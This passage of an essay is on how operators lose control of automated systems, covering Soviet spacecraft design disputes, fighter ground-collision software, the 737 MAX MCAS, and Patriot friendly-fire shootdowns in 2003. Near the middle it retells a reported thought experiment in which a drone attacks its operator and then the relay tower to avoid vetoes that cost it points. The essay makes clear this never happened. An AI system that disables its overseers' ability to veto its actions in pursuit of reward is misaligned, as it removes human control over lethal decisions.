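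In a third account, common in Western books, the doctors were responsible. Oberg wrote in 1981 that they were so afraid of a pilot interfering with the guidance system that they had the manual controls disconnected. Gerovitch disputes this, pointing out that the leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovsky, wanted to give Gagarin more to do, and that doctors thought work would distract a cosmonaut from the stresses of the flight.

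The dispute over Gagarin's instructions supports Gerovitch. In early March 1961, two of Korolev's engineers drafted long instructions covering manual orientation and retrofire. Korolev and other senior figures cut them heavily, arguing that the pilot should not actively control anything on a first flight. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, Yazdovsky, the test pilot Mark Gallay and General Nikolai Kamanin, who supervised cosmonaut training for the Air Force, fought successfully to restore the full text. Oberg has since reissued his chapter with a warning that later research overturned some of its claims. Fear of madness explains the lock, but the engineers added it to a capsule that could already fly automatically.

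They had built it that way partly because it was also a spy satellite. In September 1958 Korolev wrote to the minister above him proposing a reconnaissance satellite that could carry a person, and in May 1959 the Soviet leadership approved "Object Vostok" as a reconnaissance satellite. *Declassified Sources on Gagarin*, selected and annotated by Siddiqi, includes both documents. The Space Review accordingly treats Gagarin's ship as an offshoot of the satellite. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of the ship's main designers, said instead that he had wanted a piloted ship all along and had presented it as a satellite to win approval. Suspicious officials asked him whether the cameras were going to talk over the radio. In both accounts, the spacecraft had to work with nobody aboard. Korolev's control engineers finished the automatic system by early 1960 and only then started on the manual one.

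Gerovitch thinks historians should ask why Vostok had manual controls at all. Boris Raushenbakh, who led their development, said a cosmonaut had to be convinced he could get himself home if the automatic system and ground control both failed.

The satellite is the best-documented reason for the automation, but it does not fully explain the difference from Mercury. Mercury could also fly empty, and its designers still gave the astronaut 56 switches. The Soviet designers' opinion of the pilot probably explains more of the difference. Most of them saw the cosmonaut as a weak link who might make errors. Feoktistov told the cosmonauts openly that automatic systems would do all the work, to avoid human mistakes. The cosmonauts were also in a weak position to object. The Mercury astronauts had helped design their capsule, but the Air Force trained the cosmonauts while a separate industry built the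 spacecraft, and its engineers seldom consulted them.

### Voskhod 2

On later Vostok flights, cosmonauts tested the manual orientation system successfully and also tried out military tasks. In 1962 Kamanin concluded that a person could carry out reconnaissance, interception and attack in orbit, though interception and attack would need a more advanced spacecraft. He wrote in his diary that the central character in space was man and not an automaton. The engineers saw the same flights as proof that their automatic systems were reliable.

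When the engineers rebuilt Vostok for larger crews, under the name Voskhod, they assumed the crews would hardly ever need the manual system. To make room for new equipment on Voskhod 2, from which Alexei Leonov was to make the first spacewalk, they moved the main instrument panel, optical sight and hand controller from in front of the commander to his left.

Voskhod 2 flew in March 1965. As Leonov and his commander, Pavel Beliaev, prepared to return, an error in the automatic orientation system's mathematical model caused it to treat working thrusters as faulty and shut them down. The capsule could then no longer reach the correct attitude, and a safety circuit blocked the retrorocket. A similar interlock had obstructed Scott Carpenter three years earlier. The orientation system and the safety circuit were both doing what their designers had intended, but together they could have left the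 two men in orbit. After some deliberation, ground control ordered the crew to orient the capsule by hand.

Neither man could reach the controls from his seat, so both unbuckled their belts. Beliaev took off his helmet because he could not bend his neck in it, then lay across both seats, the only position in which he could use the controller with both hands. He kept floating up in front of the sight, so Leonov crawled under his own seat and held him down by the torso. Beliaev was then able to point the capsule correctly.

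They could not fire yet, because the capsule would be out of balance until they were back in their seats. This took 30 to 40 seconds, and they spent a few more rechecking the attitude. Carpenter's capsule had travelled about five miles for every second of delay. At that rate, the return to the seats alone would have carried Voskhod 2 some 150 to 200 miles too far. It came down in thick forest, where the crew spent two nights in the snow, sheltering from wolves in the capsule, before rescuers reached them.

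Unlike Gagarin, this crew did not need a code to unlock the controls, but the position of the controls delayed them more than entering three digits would have. The investigating commission at first criticised both the design, which made manual control impossible from the seats, and the crew, for breaking rules. Gerovitch writes that the commission dropped both criticisms from its final report, one in exchange for the other.

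Leonov had also broken rules during his spacewalk. His suit swelled until he could not get back into the airlock. He was supposed to report any emergency and wait for instructions, but he had limited oxygen and decided that only he could deal with the problem. He lowered the pressure in the suit without telling the ground, then went into the airlock headfirst, against procedure and despite more than 150 practice sessions that had trained him to do the opposite.

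### The argument over Soyuz

Soyuz, the next Soviet spacecraft, had to find other spacecraft in orbit and dock with them, and the designers and cosmonauts disagreed over whether automatic systems or the crew should do this. The designers wanted automation for normal flight and a cosmonaut as backup. They argued that automatic ships could fly without a crew first, which reduced ground testing and made later flights safer. They also expected to correct errors in flight, train cosmonauts for less time and select them by less strict standards. Boris Chertok, the leading designer of control systems, thought a good engineer could fly a spacecraft as well as a pilot, because events in orbit unfold slowly and always leave time to think.

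The cosmonauts answered that a person makes a mission more reliable by handling unforeseen problems and repairing faults. They complained that full automation cut the pilot off from his craft. They wanted designers to decide what the human would do before specifying the machinery. The *Providence* essay asked the same of weapon designers in 2024.

Soyuz gave its crew more to do than Vostok had, though mostly in monitoring equipment and dealing with faults. Specialists in human engineering described the cosmonaut as a "living link" in the control system, and measured him by reaction time and bandwidth as they would any other component. The cyberneticist Igor Poletaev had advised training operators to behave like machines, on the grounds that an operator who does not debate or digress makes fewer mistakes. Cosmonauts resented this approach. It also conflicted with the main reason for having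 them aboard, which was to handle emergencies that nobody had foreseen and no drill covered, as in Leonov's escape.

The argument was also about the role of people on the ground. Critical systems had three independent lines of control: automatic, remote and manual. But a cosmonaut needed permission from the ground before any critical action, so he did not have full control of the manual line. Vasilii Mishin, who succeeded Korolev, accepted that cosmonauts had too little influence on design. He sought to fix this by making engineers into cosmonauts, and after a fight with the Air Force, a typical Soyuz crew had a military pilot in command and a civilian engineer.

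### What happened in flight

The cosmonauts' best evidence for manual control came from Soyuz 1, in April 1967. Its orientation equipment failed in several ways, and Vladimir Komarov lined the ship up for its return using a method invented during the flight. Gagarin, who was talking to him from the ground, asked the leading control designer what they could have done without a human, and complained that the designer still did not trust cosmonauts. Then the automatic release of the parachute failed. Komarov had no manual override, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. It is uncertain whether a manual release would have saved him.

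In October 1968 Georgii Beregovoi, an experienced test pilot, made the first attempt by a Soyuz pilot to dock manually. He misread the lights on the target and failed to reach it in Soyuz 3, which helped the designers' case for automation. The engineers called it simple human error. Kamanin objected that the controls differed from those in the simulator and that Beregovoi had not had time to adjust to weightlessness. Beregovoi said the hand controllers were too sensitive, which suited an automaton but strained a human.

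Mishin then had to prove that a person could dock a Soyuz. In January 1969 he insisted on a manual attempt with Soyuz 4 and 5, although his minister pressed him to use the automatic system, which had already worked. Vladimir Shatalov succeeded after 800 practice dockings in the simulator, whereas later trainees had to do 150. Shatalov's success shows that the manual system was usable, but his 800 rehearsals also support the designers' point about the burden of training.

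That October the automatic approach system on Soyuz 8 failed about 1,000 metres from Soyuz 7. The crew asked permission to fly the rest of the way by hand. While they waited, the ships drifted about 3,000 metres apart, too far for a manual approach. When Chertok claimed that there is always time to think, he did not account for the time others take to give permission. The next day the crews could use their manual controls, and the ships came within 55 feet of each other, but the crews had no instrument to measure how fast they were closing, and every manual attempt failed. Officials blamed the cosmonauts. Chertok later admitted that the designers had overestimated what people could do and had not trained the cosmonauts for this failure.

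In August 1974 the automatic system of Soyuz 15 miscalculated its distance from the Salyut 3 space station and accelerated when it should have braked. The ship nearly hit the station. The crew let the system try again, and it made a second dangerous pass. They then proposed to dock by hand, but ground control refused because too little fuel remained. Engineers said the crew should have recognised the fault at once and switched the system off. Training officials replied that nobody had put this fault on the list of emergencies or trained the crew for it.

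The crew had been on the loop, and they mistakenly left the automatic system running after the first near miss. Gerovitch attributes the mistake to a design that kept them as passive observers and then required them to take over instantly. The Soviet authorities had another reason to blame the crew, because a Soyuz was due to dock with an Apollo the following year and the Americans had asked whether the automatic system was safe. Both men received official reprimands and never flew again.

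After Soyuz 15, mission control set up a group to work out procedures for failed approaches, and pilots took responsibility for the last 200 to 300 metres. In October 1977 the crew of Soyuz 25 flew that distance by hand. They had almost touched the Salyut 6 station when they thought they were facing its underside and turned away. They had been looking at the docking port from an angle the simulator had never shown them. Several more attempts failed, and they ran so low on fuel that they could not back away from the station.

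This was a human failure under full manual control, though repetitive training had helped to cause it. Mission planners stopped sending crews made up entirely of newcomers and made automatic docking the normal method, with cosmonauts taking over only if it failed. Future crews would therefore watch the automatic system, as the Soyuz 15 crew had done, and have to take over when it was already malfunctioning.

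## Ways in which an operator can be locked out

An operator is locked out when they are responsible for a system but cannot change what it does in time to matter, even if the controls are not locked. Gagarin's controls were locked, but he knew the code. He was arguably better placed than the crew of Soyuz 15, who had no lock but did not recognise the fault in their automatic system.

The definition concerns what operators are able to do. A crew that can see and steer but misjudges what it sees, like the crew of Soyuz 25, is making a mistake with full control. A lock-out can also be partial, since a pilot may lose the radar and keep the stick, and it can last for half a second or for a whole mission. It has at least five causes:

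| Cause | What stops the operator | Case from spaceflight | What would restore control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier built in on purpose | A code, a key or a control left out of the design | The lock on Vostok's manual controls | The code, or a control that bypasses the barrier |
| Automation with greater authority | The system blocks, cancels or outlasts the operator's commands | The interlock Carpenter had to bypass before he fired his rockets | An override that the automation cannot cancel |
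| Too little time | Events finish before a person can judge and act | Voskhod 2, whose crew needed 30 to 40 seconds to get back to their seats | Earlier warning, or fewer decisions |
| A lost communication link | Commands and information do not arrive | Moscow's one minute of radio contact with Gagarin | A second link |
| Missing knowledge | The operator does not know of the fault, or of the override | Soyuz 15 | Training and better displays |

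The causes can combine, so an override switch may remove one and leave the operator locked out by another.

### Seconds left to decide

Suppose that a ship's radar detects an incoming missile, and that an operator must decide whether to shoot it down. The time left for that decision is

**time to decide = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − firing time**

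The minimum intercept range is the shortest distance at which shooting at a missile still helps. Any closer, and the ship's weapon cannot reach the missile soon enough or the wreckage would hit the ship anyway. Tracking time is the time the system needs to establish the missile's course, and firing time is the time it needs between the order to fire and the interception.

In this invented example, a radar detects missiles at 15 km, the minimum intercept range is 1.5 km, tracking takes 10 seconds and firing takes 5. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 13.5 km in between in 45 seconds. Tracking and firing take up 15 of those seconds, which leaves the operator 30 seconds to decide. A missile three times as fast covers the same distance in 15 seconds, which leaves the operator no time to decide.

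| Missile speed | Time to cover 13.5 km | Time left to decide | Full reviews of 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 45 s | 30 s | 3 |
| 540 m/s | 25 s | 10 s | 1 |
| 900 m/s | 15 s | 0 s | 0 |

When too little time is left, a person in the loop approves the shot too late and the missile hits the ship, while a person on the loop sees the gun fire before they can check the target.

If four of the slower missiles arrive together and the operator needs 10 seconds to review each, the reviews take 40 seconds, but the operator has only 30. The third review ends just as the time runs out. The fourth ends 50 seconds after detection, when the missile, flying at 300 metres per second, has covered 15 km and reached the ship.

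A second operator would solve this problem, because each would have two missiles to review and 30 seconds to do it. Better radar also helps, but the faster the missile, the farther away the ship must detect it. To give an operator 30 seconds against the 900-metre missile, the ship would have to detect it at 42 km, where a missile that skims the waves may still be below the horizon. The easy solution is to let one decision cover all four missiles, or everything that flies towards the ship for the next ten minutes, which is what an operator does by switching Phalanx to automatic. An operator who makes that decision early can make it carefully, but has to make it before seeing any of the targets.

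### When the link fails

The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft can lose control of it when the communications link fails, even if they have plenty of time to act. Schroer (2016), who flew the Predator for the Air National Guard, explains in *Autonomous Warplanes* that commands to the Predator and the larger Reaper travelled by fibre-optic cable from the crew's control station to a ground terminal, then by radio up to a satellite and down to the aircraft. Video came back the same way. A thunderstorm, a broken component, accidental or deliberate jamming, or an attack on the ground terminal could cut off both commands and video. Schroer thought that a single storm could disable a large share of the Air Force's surveillance and combat aircraft.

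What happens next depends on how engineers programmed the weapon. Schroer's aircraft had a limited ability to follow a preset route home and could do almost nothing else alone. Its crew were completely locked out, but its missiles put nobody on the ground in danger. If engineers programmed a loitering munition to keep hunting for targets after it lost contact, the same radio failure would mean that nobody could call off its attack.

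Schroer proposed copying NASA's planetary rovers. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time, and NASA gave its rovers software to recognise features, set priorities and plan their own work. Similar software would make an aircraft less dependent on its link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomy. But the software would let the aircraft carry on without its crew rather than restore their control, and a bad choice of target by an aircraft would do much more harm than a bad choice of rock by a rover.

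### The system that takes over from F-16 pilots

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with software that takes control from the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is meant to stop a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot from flying a sound aircraft into the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, such accidents caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

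Engineers had first put six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alarm. An alarm set early enough for a conscious pilot to react will often sound when nothing is wrong, so pilots learned to ignore the alarms or switched them off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) adds that extra training had not helped either, and that neither total nor recent flying experience affected the rate of these accidents.

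Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and a digital map of the terrain. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. Several times a second, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Only when that path touches the profile does the software take control, fly the manoeuvre and then return control to the pilot.

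The engineers gave the system three rules, in strict order:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

A higher rule overrides a lower one, and preventing a crash is the lowest. If a recovery might damage the aircraft or disrupt the mission, the system becomes inactive, even though the aircraft may then crash. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that pilots turn off any automatic system that keeps interrupting them, and the system can't protect anyone once it is off.

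To find out what counted as an interruption, the engineers had test pilots fly at the ground from many angles, pull out when they got as close as they were willing to, and rate their anxiety. The pilots' limit was about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the terrain. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) gives that figure as the moment when the system acts. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it acts later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) probably reconciles the two figures, since it treats the 1.5 seconds as a margin within which all the system's errors had to fit.

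On Burns's figures, a pilot who has not reacted by the time the software takes over is already locked out, because nobody can recognise the danger and complete a recovery in the time left. The software therefore takes away almost no control that the pilot could still use. Griffin and colleagues explain that it can cancel the pilot's stick movements during the recovery, but according to Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012), the pilot can end the recovery at any time. The pilot can also pull harder than the software does. The first pilot it saved did so, reaching 7 g and clearing the ground by more than the automatic recovery would have.

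### What the pilots objected to

Pilots could also switch the whole system off, so it was useless unless they accepted it, and at first many did not. Slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) record "fierce resistance" from pilots, and a general quoted by Air Force Materiel Command spoke of "an unwilling customer". The pilots' main practical objection was to false alarms, because a needless 5 g pull-up during a strafing run or in close formation would be dangerous.

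Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision makers also objected to Auto GCAS because they believed good pilots don't crash, so only bad ones would need it. One version of this objection was that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Griffin's finding that experience made no difference is strong evidence against this belief. Supporters still found it prudent to present Auto GCAS as improving combat power as well as safety, because combat systems had priority for funding.

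The pilots were only partly responsible for the delay. Engineers demonstrated the system on an F-16 in 1998, but Griffin and colleagues write that the hardware it needed was then too expensive. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the programme had also stopped because of faulty accident data. After 2003, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, corrected the data by adding the number of hours flown, which the earlier study had left out. The corrected data showed that most deaths in fighters came from neither combat nor mechanical failure.

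Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about why they had come to trust the system. The absence of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also liked that the system flew the recovery as they would have, and that two arrowheads on the head-up display moved together as it came closer to acting. Asked how much automation they would accept on a ten-step scale, 65 per cent chose step seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human. The test pilots had worked on the system for years, so their approval is weak evidence of what pilots in an ordinary squadron would think. Lyons and colleagues also worried that a pilot might trust the system so much that he would use it as a combat tool and fly lower than he otherwise would.

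The results have been good. In one case that Shapiro describes, a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the F-16 rolled upright and climbed. Because the student was unconscious, there is little doubt that the system saved him. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Such counts depend on who is judging, because a save is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counted three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system, as saves, while the manufacturer,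 Lockheed Martin, counted only one of them.

Other air forces and services are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is set to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s are due to receive it.

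A related system for avoiding other aircraft can restrict the pilot further. Two fighters exchange data and their computers choose compatible manoeuvres from a list of nine. One, called "maintain", locks out both the stick and the pilot until the danger has passed, because a pilot who swerved on instinct could steer into the other aircraft.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 also overrode the pilots near the ground. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS read the nose angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

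On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times with the trim switches on his control wheel, but each time MCAS paused for five seconds and started again. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Two switches between the pilots' seats would have cut the power to the stabilizer's motor, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing expected crews to recognise the symptoms as an older kind of fault and follow the procedure for that fault. The evening before, a different crew in the same aircraft had used the switches and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 did not use them, and all 189 people on board died.

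The Lion Air crew had been locked out because they did not know about MCAS. Pilots had heard of it by March 2019, when it pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew threw the switches, which stopped the software but also disabled the electric trim they needed to bring the nose back up. The only alternative was a wheel that pilots turn by hand, and they could not move it at the speed they were flying. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

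Auto GCAS can roll a fighter upright and pull 5 g, which is far more authority than MCAS had, so authority alone does not explain the different outcomes. The F-16 software monitors its own components and withdraws if it cannot confirm that they are working, while MCAS acted on one bad sensor. Auto GCAS intervenes once, in the last second, and then returns control to the pilot, whereas MCAS intervened repeatedly while the crew still had time to fly the aircraft themselves. F-16 pilots can also see the arrowheads closing before a recovery and can end it at any time. Much of this came out of the long argument with the test pilots. Airline pilots had not been told about MCAS, so they could not object to it. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

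Auto GCAS also had the advantage that practically no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the engineers knew what the pilot would choose and could build that choice in. They could not do the same for a weapon, because the operator is usually there to decide whether to attack.

### A radar without an override, and a drone that attacked nobody

On 14 December 2020, in a simulated missile strike, the Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane from Beale Air Force Base in California with a pilot at the controls and a program called ARTUµ operating the radar. ARTUµ controlled whether the radar searched for enemy missile launchers or protected the aircraft, and the pilot could not overrule it. Its developers had adapted a published game-playing algorithm and trained it on a game that gave points for finding targets and deducted them if the enemy shot the U-2 down. An Air Force spokesman said the designers had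 deliberately left out a manual override "to provoke thought and learning" (quoted in Kahn, 2020, *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*).

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who speaks for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, did not believe this. He saw the test as a step towards aircraft that choose targets and fire by themselves, and pointed out that the reconnaissance had helped to select targets for the simulated strike. That is a fair objection to calling the test mere reconnaissance, although the pilot kept control of the aircraft and no real strike took place. The test fits oddly with the views of Will Roper, the Air Force official who announced it. He wrote that the Air Force was not ready for fully autonomous aircraft because an adversary could trick the software too easily, and that human pilots gave extra assurance. But the pilot in the test had no override for the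 radar, and so could not give that assurance for it.

A better-known story, that a drone "killed" its operator in an Air Force simulation, is false. The *Guardian* reported it on 1 June 2023, after Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. In his account, the drone attacked its operator because the operator sometimes forbade an attack, which deprived it of points. When it was told not to attack the operator, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered it a "plausible outcome".

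The story therefore provides no evidence of how any drone has behaved. As a thought experiment, it describes another way to lose control, in which the machine cuts the link to its operator because the link keeps it from scoring points. The fault would lie in the scoring, which rewarded destroyed sites and gave nothing for obeying a veto. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that testing is meant to find such behaviour, and that outcry over each failure teaches developers to hide their failures. He is persuasive on this, but less so when he suggests that the imaginary drone was also showing something close to the initiative that militaries want, because an operator's veto is part of the mission.

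### Locks that protect human control

Some barriers keep one person out so that another stays in control. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for American weapons in Europe, some of which were mounted on allied aircraft and missiles and guarded by only a few American soldiers. Early versions were mechanical combination locks, while later ones are electronic and can disable the weapon after repeated wrong guesses.

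A code lock on a nuclear weapon completely locks out the soldier beside it, but it gives control to the president, who is responsible for the decision, because the weapon is useless until the code arrives with an order. If the code never comes, the weapon does not explode. Gagarin, however, could have been stuck in orbit if his autopilot had failed and he had never received the code to unlock his controls. A lock that prevents someone from starting an attack is therefore much easier to justify than one that prevents someone from stopping it.

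These locks can stop a weapon from working when a president orders its use, because the codes have to travel over links that an enemy may have destroyed. For that reason the US Navy long did without them on its missile submarines and relied on procedures that required several members of the crew to act together. People also undermine locks that they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that until the late 1970s the Air Force had set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

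### How far the comparison with spaceflight holds

The main lesson for weapons from Mercury, Vostok and Soyuz concerns how operators take control. A weapon's stop button, like the manual controls that saved Glenn and Armstrong, must not depend on the part that has failed. An operator cannot rely on a button that sends its signal through the faulty computer. Operators watching an automatic weapon will usually get as little warning as Carpenter did, as Patriot crews found in 2003 when their batteries shot down friendly aircraft. An officer who has to ask a distant headquarters before breaking off an attack faces a delay like that of the Soyuz 8 crew, whose spacecraft drifted while they waited for permission.

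Overriding an automatic system is in one respect easier with a weapon than with a space capsule, because someone who cancels an attack often has nothing further to do. An astronaut who switched off the automatic system still had to bring the capsule home, which took skill and fuel. The difference is smaller in defence, where cancelling a shot may mean that an incoming missile hits the ship.

The comparison fails because different people bear the risk. Astronauts and cosmonauts had volunteered, and they risked mainly their own lives. They wanted an override because they would die if the automation failed. The crew of a distant drone are in no danger from their own missile, and the people who are in danger have not agreed to the risk and have no controls. The argument for trusting a pilot because he is aboard therefore does not apply to a drone crew.

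Weapons also differ from spacecraft because an enemy may deliberately try to defeat the operator's control. Mercury's thrusters stuck by accident, and a second set was a good safeguard because both sets were unlikely to fail by chance on the same day. An opponent who has studied a weapon can jam the main link and the spare together, disguise a target, or send four missiles because he knows the operator has time for only three. A safety record from peacetime tests is little help in predicting how often opponents will do this.

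Mercury also had many people supporting each machine, with a chain of tracking stations and a control centre full of engineers for one astronaut in one capsule. The plan for drone swarms is to have one operator for many aircraft. If 20 aircraft each needed a 10-second review at the same moment, the operator would take more than three minutes to answer the last one.

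## Supervising a weapon that fires by itself

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although each battery had a crew whose duties included preventing such mistakes. Patriot can fire by itself while its crew watches, so armies that use it have long experience of keeping a human on the loop. Each crew supervised only one system, a much easier job than the one planned for drone swarm operators.

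### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It compares the object's flight profile with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The battery also sends a coded radio query called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The computer then shows the crew a symbol for the type of object it has identified.

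Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the operator is on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

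Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thinks that the Army was too pleased with the result and began to trust the mode without question.

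To veto a mistaken shot, an operator has to notice the track, suspect that its symbol is wrong, find evidence from another source and halt the engagement in time. An operator in semi-automatic mode needs the same suspicion and evidence to refuse permission, so catching an error takes as much work in either mode.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, reports that as the aircraft began its descent, the symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000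 feet and killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*).

The inquiry found that the stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because it had lost power. The crew got no cockpit warning, so they had no reason to use their procedure for flying without IFF. The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

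American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but criticised the rules and the training. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they would have risked being hit by what looked like a real missile.

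According to the inquiry's summary, the crew launched the missile, so for this shot they may have been in the loop rather than on it. They had working controls and a minute to use them, but they were effectively locked out because they didn't know the symbol was wrong, and everything they could see supported it.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

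It is less clear what the Patriot crew saw or did. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, taking cover moved them from on the loop to out of it. However, StrategyPage gives no source, and in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) an unnamed defence official gives a simpler explanation, that nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. There is also no published figure for how long the crew had to break the lock.

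By then, allied pilots had become a second, improvised check on Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the military historian Lambeth on what pilots did when a Patriot radar locked on to them. They dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), turned hard and called the airborne control aircraft to have the battery break its lock.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire unless somebody made a launcher ready.

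The new arrangement failed on 2 April. As Hawley reconstructs it, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30. Hawley does not say how long the director had, though he notes that with ballistic missiles there is often too little time even to ask a higher headquarters for permission.

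NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found that two batteries misidentified the aircraft as a missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. He accuses the board of hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. His objection is persuasive as far as the director's order goes, because the order would have been harmless in the other mode.

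The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This stopped the accidents, but it also effectively removed Patriot from combat, since permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

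### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and no missile caused damage or loss of life. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units.

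A system that seldom makes mistakes can still be dangerous to trust. Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. But Patriot carried out only eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to trust a missile symbol needs the second figure. Crews had been trained to trust the system, which suited a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, but this war had far more friendly aircraft than missiles.

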